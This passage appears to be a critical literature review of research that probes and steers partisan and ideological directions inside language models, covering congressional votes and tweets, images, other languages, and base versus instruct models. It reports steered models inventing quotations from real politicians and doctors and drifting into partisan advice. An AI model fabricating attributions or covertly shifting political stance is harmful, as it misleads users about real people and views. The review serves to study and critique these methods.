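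In Llama-2, the labels in the first task moved against the steering and the rewrites moved with it, but both results could come from a shift in what the model treats as the political centre. If the centre moves left, an ordinary statement looks conservative, and a rewrite aimed at the centre comes out liberal. This is a good argument for some shared representation behind the two tasks. It also means that researchers have to predict the sign for each task separately before seeing the results, because otherwise almost any pattern could count as transfer. Llama-2's votes are harder to explain this way, since a conservative persona with a more conservative centre has no obvious reason to prefer Biden.

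### From text to images

The 2026 thesis mainly adds experiments on images. Qwen3-VL, which accepts text and images, turns image patches into vectors and processes them in the same layers as text tokens. Zhang applied probes trained on text prompts about lawmakers to these image vectors. For 550 official portraits of members of Congress, the average probe score correlated at 0.54 with the member's voting score. For 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, the correlation was 0.58 after averaging by member.

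Zhang notes that the portrait result could come from the model recognising the politicians. It could also come from gender, because women made up a much larger share of the Democrats than of the Republicans in that Congress. On 25,000 ordinary photographs, the probes scored cattle, cowboys and gas stations as conservative, and dense cities, diverse crowds and public transport as liberal. These are American stereotypes, but finding them in the hidden states doesn't show that the model uses them.

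Zhang tested this causally by steering Janus-Pro, which uses a language model to generate images one token at a time. With the prompt "A politician", liberal steering produced softer facial expressions and conservative steering produced a stiffer posture. Zhang also steered images of Hillary Clinton both ways at a strength of 100. With liberal steering, she wore a Zhongshan suit, the style associated with Mao, and stood among a crowd of comrades. With conservative steering, she wore a black leather jacket and the scene was darker. So a direction learned from text can change images, at least in these examples.

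What the direction represents in images is less clear. A Zhongshan suit is unrelated to the liberal end of the US Congress. The steering strength is also more than three times the highest that Zhang used for text, so the images may show the effect of pushing hidden states far outside their normal range. Zhang presents the images as examples, without ratings by independent judges or a comparison with random directions.

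Zhang argues in the thesis that the direction probably encodes more than a named politician's party, because these effects are so broad. The bias and rewriting tasks support this, since their prompts name no politicians. The portraits are weaker evidence, because the model may still be identifying the person.

### Applying English directions in other languages

Zhang's text experiments were all in English and about American politics. Nourji provides some evidence that the relevant heads also matter elsewhere, having trained new probes on the voting scores of members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004. These probes predicted less well than the American ones, with best-head correlations of 0.415 in Llama-2, 0.667 in Llama-3.1 and 0.458 in Qwen, but largely the same heads did best in both settings. The two rankings of heads correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, compared with at most 0.62 when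 one ranking came from the name-reversal prompt. However, Nourji did no steering, and a head can represent American and European ideology along different directions.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used steering to test transfer between languages. They used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with answer options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It scores the respondent from −10 to 10 on an economic scale (left to right) and a social scale (libertarian to authoritarian). They compared seven models in 14 languages without steering, but steered only Llama-3.1 8B.

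Gurgurov and colleagues chose the heads with probes trained on English texts, 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative. The best probe, in layer 30, had an accuracy of 90%. For each chosen head, they used the mean difference between the two classes as the direction, instead of the probe's weights. In their main setting, they steered 256 of the model's 1,024 heads, far more than Kim and colleagues or Zhang did, at a strength of 25.

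In English, steering moved the model's average position toward the intended side with all eleven versions of the instruction. The English directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Gurgurov and colleagues plot these shifts but don't report their sizes. They do report how many of the 62 statements the model refused to answer or gave no usable answer to, and these counts show that the transfer was uneven. The table gives the average counts at α = 25.

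| Language | Without steering | Pushed conservative | Pushed liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

The model lost more than half of its answers under the liberal push in Turkish and about 40% under the conservative push in Romanian, while Slovenian was almost unaffected. At α = 30, Romanian lost more than half in both directions. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the model saw more training data in some languages than in others. That doesn't fit well with the results for French, which did worse than Slovenian even though Llama-3.1 officially supports French and not Slovenian. The amount of data also wouldn't explain why Turkish lost so many answers under the liberal push and Romanian under the conservative one. *Understanding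 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the strength needed may vary from input to input. It could also vary between languages, so that α = 25 is suitable for one and too strong for another.

Lost answers also make the compass positions harder to interpret. The scoring adds up weighted answers from a starting point very close to the centre. If a failed answer adds nothing, the score of a model that loses many answers moves toward the centre, which looks like a rightward shift when the model starts on the left. The English results and the Slovenian results at α = 25 are largely free of this problem, so they are the study's best evidence that the steering changed opinions.

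Changing the language of the test can also move a model's score without any steering, often by about 0.5 to 0.8 compass points according to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026). But the order of assigned political personas usually stays the same, which suggests a broadly shared representation with some displacement for each language. A steered shift of less than a point would therefore be no larger than the effect of translation.

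The effects of training a model on political preferences seem to carry over between languages more evenly than the effects of steering. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, 2026) trained models toward left or right views with English data alone and found that opinions shifted almost uniformly in five Western languages. This suggests that steering is uneven partly because it adds a fixed vector, not only because the languages lack shared political content. The comparison is loose because the models and questionnaires differed and Turkish was not among the five languages.

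Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, used a separate direction for each language to try to bring the Political Compass scores of Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat closer to neutral. The reductions in distance from neutral were uneven, mainly in Asian languages with little training data. Rotating each language's hidden states to match the English ones before computing a common direction gave much more consistent results.

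That improvement may not be due to the rotation alone. Nadeem and colleagues also reduced the steering strength whenever the model was uncertain about its next token, which could have prevented overshooting by itself. In addition, they count any movement toward zero as a reduction in bias, but simply making the answers more random would also move the average toward zero. A random-direction control is therefore even more important here than when the aim is to move a model to one side.

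### Rewording a question and changing the task

Gurgurov and colleagues' eleven versions differ only in the instruction before each statement, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" or "Give your verdict on the following proposition". The model always gave its most likely answer, with no random sampling, so any differences between the eleven English runs came from the instruction. The runs agreed, which shows that the shift doesn't depend on one particular wording.

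Answers to individual statements may still have moved the wrong way. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that in many datasets almost half of the inputs moved opposite to the intended direction. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that all seven prompt types they compared had the intended effect on average, but individual samples often moved the other way. A compass position combines 62 answers, so it can move to the right while many of them move to the left. Results for each statement would show how common this was in the political test.

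Rewording the instruction also can't show whether steering makes a model more likely to disagree in general. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a mean-difference direction meant to reduce flattering agreement with users. On opinion questions with two comparable sides, steering reduced agreement with one side by 92% and with the other by 75%. A direction like this could shift a compass score with every version of the instruction, so a test would also need opposite wordings of the statements themselves.

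Rewording keeps the expected answer the same, so if the eleven runs had disagreed, the fault would have lain with the steering or the questionnaire. A disagreement between tasks is harder to interpret, because the correct sign may change, as with Llama-2's labels and rewrites, or a persona may fix the answer in advance. But only a change of task can show that a direction affects more than how a model fills in a questionnaire.

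Both studies tested Llama-3.1 8B. In Gurgurov and colleagues' study, its compass position moved the intended way with every instruction, while in Zhang's labelling task the sign of the correlation depended on the number of heads. This difference may come from the method rather than the task, since Gurgurov and colleagues used mean differences in 256 heads and Zhang used probe weights in at most 96. Applying one direction to the questionnaire, labelling and rewriting tasks, with the same heads and strength, would separate the effect of the task from that of the method.

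## A partisan direction from congressional tweets, amplified and removed

Roll-call votes don't show how lawmakers argue, so in *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam built a partisan direction from their tweets and tested it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tam steered the model along this direction and also tested removing the direction, which Kim and colleagues had not reported doing.

### Reading party from a tweet

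The data are 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labeled with its author's party. Tam first showed the model single tweets and asked for the author's party, which it identified correctly 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a logistic probe on the hidden states after each of the 32 layers. Probes on the first five layers had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.70. The AUC exceeded 0.92 by layer 14 and rose slowly to 0.945 at the last layer.

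Tam chose to intervene at layer 18, although the direction could be read slightly better from later layers. A change at the last layer would have no further layers to act on it, and at layer 14 the representation has only just become stable. The late heads in Llama-2 support this reasoning, since they predicted well but did not steer the output. Tam reports no steering experiments at other layers, though the choice of layer can matter a great deal. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, a steering vector pushed behaviour the wrong way at most layers.

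At layer 18, the probe's direction ŵ separated the parties' tweets with an AUC of 0.945. The cross-validated AUC, computed only on tweets left out of each probe's training, was 0.935 and is the safer figure to use. The mean difference reached only 0.715. Tam takes this gap as a sign that partisanship has more than one dimension, but uneven scatter within each party could also produce it. Gurgurov and colleagues had steered with the mean difference in individual heads of Llama 3.1 8B, but Tam did not steer with it. Comparing the effects of steering with the two directions at layer 18 would take little extra work.

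The probe's success is also hard to reconcile with the model's own accuracy of 64.4%. Tam attributes that accuracy partly to the many tweets with no partisan content, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus". The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes a senator's remark about fresh snow at Christmas and a tweet that is only a link. But such tweets can't explain the whole gap between the probe and the model. Suppose the model named the party correctly whenever a tweet had partisan content and guessed otherwise, with both parties equally common. Its accuracy of 64.4% would then mean that about 71% of tweets had no partisan content, and even a perfect classifier relying on partisan content would reach an AUC of only about 0.75.

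The probe must therefore pick up something that the model's answers don't reflect. Tam thinks the model contains more partisan information than appears in its answers. Alternatively, the probe may partly recognise authors. Each member wrote many tweets, and Tam doesn't mention keeping all of a member's tweets in either the training set or the test set. The probe could then learn a senator's home state or habits of phrasing and predict party from those. Testing it on members absent from its training data would show how much this matters.

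### Pushing left and right

Tam wrote 150 prompts that the model could plausibly complete in either party's favour, on contested issues such as health care, taxes and affirmative action. The pushes were 15% to 30% of the hidden state's length. The table summarises the five contested prompts whose completions Tam prints.

| Prompt and strength | Pushed left | Pushed right | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
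| Medicare for All would (0.15) | Cover everyone more fairly and effectively | Be a nightmare for taxpayers | Be a step back for patients and doctors |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would (0.2) | Raise pay for about 41 million workers | Cost the average family about $1,200 a year | Help low earners but perhaps cost jobs |
| Repealing Obamacare would (0.2) | Be reckless | Raise costs for people who are already ill | Cause a public health crisis |
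| Packing the Supreme Court would be (0.2) | A grave threat to democracy | A power grab by Trump, though 13 justices would be constitutional | A disaster for democracy |
| Bernie Sanders represents (0.3) | The progressive wing and the working class | The radical left | Vermont in the Senate |

The answers on Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, clearly reverse stance. On Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, both pushes produced opposition to repeal. The left push attributed this opposition to Harry Reid, a former Democratic Senate leader, and the right push cited three medical associations. Tam counts this as a change of register, the same position in a different style. But opposing repeal is the Democratic position, so the right push also failed to move the stance to the right. If a failed reversal can count as a change of register, almost any pair of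 completions will fit one of the patterns.

On court-packing, both completions went against the direction of steering. Some Democrats supported adding justices, and Republicans opposed it. Steering left produced an attack on the idea, while steering right produced text blaming Trump, followed by a defence of the legality of court-packing.

By this reading, seven of the ten pushed completions in the table leaned the intended way. With even odds on each completion, a result at least that good would occur about one time in six. Five prompts chosen as illustrations can't establish a success rate for all 150, but these five don't support Tam's description of the changes as "systematic and predictable." Tam acknowledges in the follow-up paper, *The Neutral Mask*, that the push sometimes produced left-leaning text when right-leaning text was expected, and vice versa, but doesn't say how often.

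These reversals may occur because court-packing has a different direction from health care. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes unreliable steering mainly to a concept having different directions in different texts, and less to a wrong choice of strength. The direction may also determine the speaker more than the position, which would be a natural result of training a probe to recognise who wrote a tweet. Steering left on court-packing did produce a Democrat, Barack Obama, but one who opposed the idea.

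Another possible cause is the way the push is calculated. Tam describes it as proportional to the hidden state's existing score along ŵ. If that score sets the sign of the push as well as its size, a "rightward" push would move text that already scores left further left.

The pushes were probably very large compared with ordinary partisan variation. For comparison, *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) steered moral reasoning with pushes of 9% to 14% of the hidden state's length, and found that 94.2% of the numbers in the hidden state stayed within three standard deviations of their usual averages. Tam reports no such check, and it might not reveal the problem, because small changes to each of the 4,096 numbers can add up to a huge shift along ŵ.

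In Tam's follow-up, Democratic tweets had an average score of −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080, a gap of 0.166. The strength that *Rule vs. Consequence* used in a Llama model implies hidden states with a length of 14 to 22. If Tam's hidden states are similar in length and ŵ has length one, even the weakest push shifts the score by about 2, roughly twelve times the gap between the parties. The completions would then show how the model responds to a signal far stronger than congressional tweets normally produce.

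### What remained after ablation

Removing the component along ŵ gave uneven results. The Sanders completion became a plain biographical statement, and the one on the minimum wage was balanced. The completion on Obamacare still leaned left, while the one on Medicare for All leaned right. Tam describes the court-packing completion as left-leaning, but the printed text condemns court-packing, which is closer to a right-leaning position.

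Tam prints no completions from the unmodified model alongside these, so it is uncertain whether the leans were there before the ablation. The follow-up gives the same model's ordinary answer on Medicare for All, which is a neutral description of the proposal. If the model would also have answered neutrally in the first experiment, the ablation introduced the conservative lean. However, the follow-up's answers read like a chatbot's, while the earlier completions read like news articles, so Tam may have prompted the model differently.

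Setting the component to zero is also not the same as making it neutral. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place interventions on a scale where 1 is the normal signal, −1 is the signal from a matched prompt of the opposite class, and 0 is the midpoint between them. They found that zeroing a component falls at a different point on this scale for each prompt.

In Tam's case, zero is close to the midpoint between the two parties' tweets. But the 84 prompts in the follow-up scored 0.169 on average, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, even though the answers were balanced. Zeroing the component in such a prompt shifts it left by about as much as the gap between the parties. The ablation therefore adds a small leftward push as well as removing the component, though this push can't explain the conservative completions. Replacing the component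 with its average over similar prompts would avoid most of the push.

Tam offers three explanations for the remaining lean, which could all be true together:

- The model may have a leftward bias from its training texts or human raters that is spread through its weights and not concentrated along one direction.
- Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, of which the ablation removed one.
- Later layers may rebuild the partisan signal after layer 18.

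A general leftward bias doesn't fit well with leans in both directions. Tam's sparse autoencoder results give some support to the idea of several dimensions. At layer 18, a probe limited to the autoencoder's 64 active features reached an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the full hidden state, and by the last layer the two scores were nearly equal. Tam concludes that partisan information is more spread out in the middle of the model. The most predictive features also concerned different themes, including voting rights and attacks on the Biden administration.

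Rebuilding is also plausible. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B and most other model families they examined, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. They found the effect strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which include layer 18. They suggest that it helps explain why steering needs such strong pushes, but they did not test political directions.

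Training a new probe after the ablation would help distinguish the three explanations. If the probe can still detect party at layer 18, the ablation left partisan information in other dimensions. If it can't at layer 18 but can at layer 25, later layers have rebuilt the signal. If it fails at every layer and the generated text still has a partisan lean, the lean probably comes from something other than a linear party signal, such as stock phrases that the model associates with a topic.

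Even a successful new probe would not prove that partisanship needs many dimensions, because ŵ may have been the wrong direction to remove. Linear probes use the difference between the two classes' average hidden states. Removing ŵ can leave most of that difference in place, while removing the mean difference eliminates it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that after 32 rounds of finding and removing directions that predict whether an answer is correct, probes in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters still had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75. A method that learns which direction to remove lowered the AUC in the same models to about 0.5, which is chance level. *LIBERTy* (2026) describes another option, LEACE, which removes all linearly encoded information about a concept while changing the rest as little as possible.

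The decisive test would be to measure the lean of the generated text. If the lean disappears once LEACE has removed all linear party information at layer 18, the missing dimensions were responsible. If it disappears only when the removal is repeated at every later layer, those layers were rebuilding the party information. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes a similar comparison in Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times. Removing one concept's direction during the second pass changed none of 42 answers, because later passes restored it. Removing ten directions left only 6 answers unchanged. A political version of this experiment would also need to remove ten random directions, to rule out general damage to the model as the cause.

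A model may rebuild a signal after ablation without detecting the loss and repairing it. Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of 81 later components in four models responded in proportion to the signal on a true-or-false task, and most of these opposed it even before ablation. Weakening the signal weakened their opposition, which looks like repair. Removing the partisan component in steps would show whether political answers follow the same pattern.

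### Invented quotations and changed advice

The most worrying side effect is that the model invented quotations from real people. At the weakest strength, the right push on Medicare for All produced a statement attributed to Mo Brooks, then a Republican congressman, predicting a tax increase of 20% to 30%. The left push on court-packing placed Obama at a Democratic fundraiser. Tam could not find a source for any of the specific statements. Elsewhere in the 150 prompts, left pushes produced invented statements by Anthony Fauci and Senator Debbie Stabenow, among others. Right pushes produced invented statements by the doctors Marc Siegel and Paul Offit.

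Tam argues that these errors aren't random, because steering toward a side produces names of real speakers from that side. That holds for the politicians, but Offit is best known for defending vaccines and is not an obvious voice of the right. The ablated court-packing completion also has an invented byline, naming the law professor Jonathan Turley. The model can therefore invent attributions without being steered to either side, and we would need to count those in unmodified completions to know how many more steering adds.

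Tam also steered five prompts with no explicit political content, all at a strength of 0.15. Asked what the American Dream means today, the model discussed a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates about injustice toward Black Americans when steered left, and an episode of the conservative *Federalist Radio Hour* when steered right. Asked where to move, it recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. These changes are side effects if the goal is to change only policy opinions, but not if the direction is meant to represent a partisan speaker.

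A third prompt, on the challenges facing young people, also gave different answers, but the one steered right emphasised affordable housing and a living wage, which sounds more like the left. Tam counts the answers about cars and home energy as unaffected and infers that the direction acts only on culturally loaded topics. The two energy answers are nearly identical, but the car answers differ. The model answered with a Honda CR-V when steered left and a list headed by electric and hybrid cars when steered right, which is not the expected partisan difference. Home energy is also a questionable example of a neutral topic, since Americans disagree politically about gas and solar power.

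### Examples without scores

Tam sorts the completions into patterns but does not report how often they moved left or right, and includes no random-direction control or measure of coherence. Without scores, there is no dose-response curve. The steering strength also varies across the printed prompts, and Tam does not explain how the strengths were chosen. If Tam tried several and kept the clearest result, the examples would make the steering look more reliable than it is.

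Pushing the model equally hard in opposite directions provides a partial control. But pushing it back and forth along a random direction would also produce two different texts, and a reader who knows which one was meant to be conservative can often find something conservative in it. Tam's label for the ablated court-packing text shows how uncertain such judgements can be. If the model samples its words randomly, a prompt such as "Medicare for All would" might also lead to praise in one run and criticism in the next, even without steering.

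The scoring can be simple. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (1) and averaged the labels. Tam's ablations would need a third label for balanced answers. For the pushes, raters could see each pair of completions without knowing which was which and choose the more conservative one. If they chose correctly in about 59% of 150 pairs, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance.

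*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* uses a fuller design. Jung and colleagues generated 100 stories per condition from matching random seeds, had a model annotate them without being told the condition, and included broken stories in the count. Their pilot also showed that decoding accuracy can't replace such measurements. Probes decoded the next event about equally well in OLMo and Gemma, but steering worked only in OLMo.

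A random-direction control would matter most for judging individual examples. *How Far Can You Steer?* found a clear average difference, but only 72.5% of its individual settings exceeded nearly all of their random comparisons of equal length. Shuffling the party labels before training the probe would be a more demanding control, if Tam also reported how closely the resulting directions matched ŵ. When *SteerCheck* randomly reversed the labels within pairs of examples, a quarter of the resulting directions still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real direction.

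Some of Tam's contrasts, such as the two lists of cities, are so apt that the direction very probably influences partisan content. It is still unknown how often it does so and how much of the effect is specific to ŵ. Blind scoring of the existing completions for the 150 prompts would largely answer the first question, but the second requires new runs with random directions.

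## The same partisan direction before and after alignment training

Tam's first experiments used only the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, so they couldn't show whether the partisan direction came from the original training text or from alignment training, the later training that turns a base model into a well-behaved assistant. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared the base and instruct versions and concluded that alignment training kept the partisan structure but cut its connection to the model's output. The two versions do generate sharply different text, but the evidence that the connection was cut is much weaker.

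### Scores for 84 prompts

Tam wrote 84 sentence openings on contested issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak, and had both models complete each one. Tam also scored the models' hidden states after layer 18 along the direction learned from congressional tweets, where positive values are Republican.

| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
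| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The base model often took a side. It completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes", its highest-scoring prompt, in the voice of that conservative think tank, and "The ACLU fights for", its lowest-scoring prompt, in the voice of that civil liberties group. It called abortion access a right and Medicare for All a disaster. The instruct model described both organisations from the outside and listed arguments for and against abortion access. The two models gave similar advice on how to cook a steak, and their scores on that prompt were almost the same.

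A range depends only on the highest and lowest prompts, and the Heritage Foundation prompt lies almost five standard deviations above the base model's average. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would fall to about 0.20, still nearly three times the instruct model's, so that prompt alone does not explain the narrowing.

It is less clear whether partisanship narrowed, because Tam trained the probe only on the instruct model. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores can't be read as partisan leanings without a probe trained on that model, but also reports that the base model's texts follow its scores. Running the congressional tweets through the base model would help. If their scores were also about three times as spread out as in the instruct model, the difference would be one of scale and have little to do with how the models treat political prompts.

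The prompt format could also have narrowed the range. An instruct model usually receives its input in a chat template, fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. In the first study, Tam analysed the hidden state of the last token. If Tam did the same here and used a template, that token was identical for all 84 prompts in the instruct model, while in the base model it depended on the last word of each prompt. Scores read from an identical token would probably vary less, regardless of how training had affected political content. Tam doesn't describe the prompt format, so the use of a template is inferred from the style of the answers.

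### Balanced answers with a Republican score

The instruct model's average score of 0.169 is on the Republican side, yet its answers did not lean right. To find out why, Tam used the sparse autoencoder trained on the tweets, which rebuilds a hidden state as

h ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant vector added to every text. Scoring each part along the partisan direction splits the average into three:

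| Part of the score | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | 0.114 | 68% |
| Active features | 0.041 | 24% |
| What the autoencoder fails to rebuild | 0.013 | 8% |

The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't reflect an opinion about any of them. It also can't literally be the average position of the congressional training tweets on the partisan scale, as Tam claims, because Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080, and no mixture of the two can average 0.114. The autoencoder learns its constant together with its features, and the features presumably shift typical tweets back toward zero. The 68% therefore depends on how this particular autoencoder divides positions on the scale between its constant and its features, and another one trained on the same tweets might give a different percentage.

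The features' net contribution of 0.041 is the difference between two much larger totals. On a typical prompt, about 34 features push toward the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 push toward the Democratic side by 0.191. Feature 32143 contributes about 0.03, which Tam reports as 79.4% of the net contribution. This is only about 14% of the total Republican push, but the feature is the largest contributor on 83 of the 84 prompts.

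Feature 32143 seems to represent a style. The 20 tweets that activate it most cover subjects including fentanyl, civil rights and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, but they share numbered items, lettered sub-points, cited statistics and the tone of an official inquiry. Eighteen of them came from Republicans. Tam infers that alignment training taught the model to write in this formal, itemised style, and that the score looks Republican because Republicans used the style more in these tweets. On this account, a numbered list of arguments for expanding Medicare would score as slightly more Republican than the same arguments in ordinary prose.

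This is a good explanation of part of the score, but Tam doesn't report how active the feature is in the base model, which would show whether alignment training made it more active. The 18 Republican tweets could also come from a few members who like numbered threads, in which case the format wouldn't be typical of the party.

The label needs a causal test as well. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in the small model Gemma-2-2B-it whose most activating texts were disclaimers about being an AI. When they steered the model against this feature, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share using a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The texts that activated the feature did not predict its effect on the output. Tam also steered with feature 32143 but prints none of the resulting texts, so it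 is unknown whether adding the feature produces more lists.

Layout can distort a partisan score just as topic can. Researchers could reduce this problem by rewriting each tweet in one neutral format before training, or by scoring the same argument as both prose and a list. Otherwise, a small shift along such a direction may reflect a change in style rather than stance. Layout could also have contributed to the mismatch that Kim and colleagues found, in which their probes gave slightly conservative scores to essays written without steering, although similar essays read as liberal.

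### Silent policy features

Five other features had recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration or advocacy for progressive laws, but none of them activated on any prompt in the instruct model. Tam treats this as evidence that the positive score is unrelated to policy.

The contrast with the base model is small. Tam names only seven cases in which a feature was active in the base model, out of a possible 420 (five features on each of 84 prompts). Three of the seven were on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The features were barely involved in either model's political answers, perhaps because the autoencoder learned them from complete tweets and the prompts are unfinished sentences.

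The two models also activated different features more generally. Across all prompts, the base model activated 706 features and the instruct model 244, and on an average prompt they shared only 18 of the 64 active features. A chat template could cause much of this too, since 84 hidden states from the same recurring token would probably share many features.

### Steering both models

To test cause and effect, Tam steered both models at layer 18 along six directions while they answered 12 of the prompts. The directions were the two policy features just described, three features that Tam classed as style, and the full partisan direction as a comparison. Using five steering strengths (−6, −3, 0, 3 and 6) for each direction gave 360 texts per model, of which 288 were steered, since strength 0 changes nothing.

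The table shows how far a push of 6 moved the partisan score, and how this compares with the full direction.

| Direction | Type | Change in score | Size relative to full direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full partisan direction | Comparison | 12.00 | 100% |
| Attacks on Biden (9036) | Policy | 1.46 | 12% |
| Progressive advocacy (19268) | Policy | −1.28 | 11% |
| Formal discourse (32143) | Style | 0.44 | 4% |
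| Energy, taxes and spending (25717) | Style | 1.29 | 11% |
| Institutional voice (9202) | Style | −1.16 | 10% |

Two of the style features change the score about as much as the policy features do, so a researcher could not tell from the scores alone which kind of feature had changed.

Tam reports that the base model's text took the steered position on political prompts, while the instruct model's text stayed balanced throughout. When steered toward attacks on Biden, the base model called federal diversity programs a joke, but the instruct model described what the programs are designed to promote. Both models still gave a practical steak recipe when steered.

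Tam concludes from this that alignment training "severs the causal pathway" between these directions and the model's text. The instruct model would still represent partisanship but not express it, which Tam calls functional neutrality. Tam considers this neutrality fragile, because a model that picks up a user's politics during a conversation might start to write partisan text again. The experiments didn't include any such conversations.

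### How much the printed texts show

The joke about diversity programs is the only clear change of stance in the printed examples. The base model's unsteered output already described the programs as a good idea, and steering toward progressive advocacy changed this to a moral imperative. On abortion, the unsteered text and the text steered in the same direction both favour access, and both open with the claim that it should be a right and not a privilege. Both also mention the cost of an abortion, but the steered text adds a federal funding ban and its effect on poorer people, while the unsteered text adds the many counties without a provider.

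The instruct model's texts also changed a little. When steered in the progressive direction, its answer on diversity programs mentioned historical and systemic barriers facing marginalised groups. When steered the opposite way, it wrote about respecting the differences of all employees. Tam calls this a subtle shift of framing, and it is in the expected direction. If the shift occurred across many prompts, steering would still have a weak effect on the instruct model's output.

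As in the first study, Tam doesn't score the texts or include random directions. A base model continuing a sentence may be easier to divert than a model trained to answer in a set format. Steering both models along random directions at the same strength would show how much of the difference between them comes from this. The one clear reversal also repeats the word "race" three times in a row, which may be an early sign of damaged text.

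### Score shifts that follow from arithmetic

Tam found that steering moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models, and takes this to mean that the instruct model's representations still respond while its text does not. But the equality follows from the definition of the score. If a researcher adds αd to a hidden state h, the score along w changes by

(h + αd)·w − h·w = α(d·w)

The hidden state cancels out, so the change in score depends only on the vector added and the direction used to measure it. It would be the same in any model with hidden states of this size, even an untrained one. Tam points out this dependence on the dot product but still counts the equal shifts as support for the conclusion. Measuring the score again at layer 25 would be informative, because the layers in between might preserve the shift in one model and cancel it in the other.

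If the partisan direction were a unit vector, a push of 6 along it would change the score by 6. The table shows a change of 12, so the vector must have been longer. The push had a length of 6 if Tam rescaled the vector to length one before adding it, and about 8.5 if not.

### Weak features or a blocked path

The policy features overlap only weakly with the partisan direction, so moving the score by 12 with the feature for attacks on Biden would take a strength of about 49. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average hidden-state length of about 35 at layer 19 of the same instruct model, so this push would be longer than the average hidden state. The instruct model's resistance to two policy features is therefore weak evidence about how it would respond to the whole direction.

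Studies that successfully steered the same model with single features have also used higher strengths than Tam, who stopped at 6. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a strength of 10 to add a feature for encyclopedic writing about AI. Its vocabulary then appeared in 50% to 80% of answers about soup, car engines and flat tyres, and most of the text remained varied and free of repetition. Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, used strengths of 8 to 14 at layer 15 to make the model express particular emotions. These studies concern style and emotion, so they don't show that a political feature would work at 10, but given their results, we can't safely conclude from Tam's failure at 6 that the path is blocked.

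Some of the evidence favours Tam. A change of 1.46 is small next to 12, but it is four to nine times the gap between the average Democratic and Republican tweet, depending on the scale of the vector. The same features at the same strengths also had at least some effect on the base model, which weak overlap alone can't explain. Alignment training, or the prompt format that comes with it, probably makes the model harder to steer with these features.

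### What happened with the full direction

The most important comparison is the one with the full partisan direction. Tam tested it but reports only the change in its score. For both models, Tam doesn't print any of the texts produced by steering with this direction or describe them separately.

In Tam's first study, pushing the hidden state along this direction by 15% to 30% of its length reversed some of the instruct model's stances. The strongest push in the new test has a length of 35, which is 17% or 24% of the hidden state's length, depending on whether Tam rescaled the vector. If nothing else had changed, the instruct model should have produced some partisan text this time too.

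If it did, alignment training had not cut the path from the full direction to the output. If it didn't, something other than alignment training must explain the difference, because both studies steered the same instruct model. Tam cites the earlier reversals as proof that the partisan structure can be reactivated. That fits the claim that neutrality is fragile, but it conflicts with the claim that the path is cut, because the path must be at least partly open if a strong push along one direction still reaches the output.

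The most likely explanation is a difference in prompt format, though this is again an inference, based on the style of the answers. If the second study used a chat template, that would explain the change, because the template marks the text as a question to an assistant, and alignment training mostly teaches the model how to respond in that setting. Without the template, the instruct model may behave more like its base version and be easier to steer. Zhang's simulated votes suggest something similar, since steering had almost no effect when the prompt included a liberal persona.

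The opening words could also matter. Tam cites research suggesting that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that has to continue "Medicare for All would" must predict what the policy would do, while a model that writes its own opening can define the policy and then list arguments on both sides.

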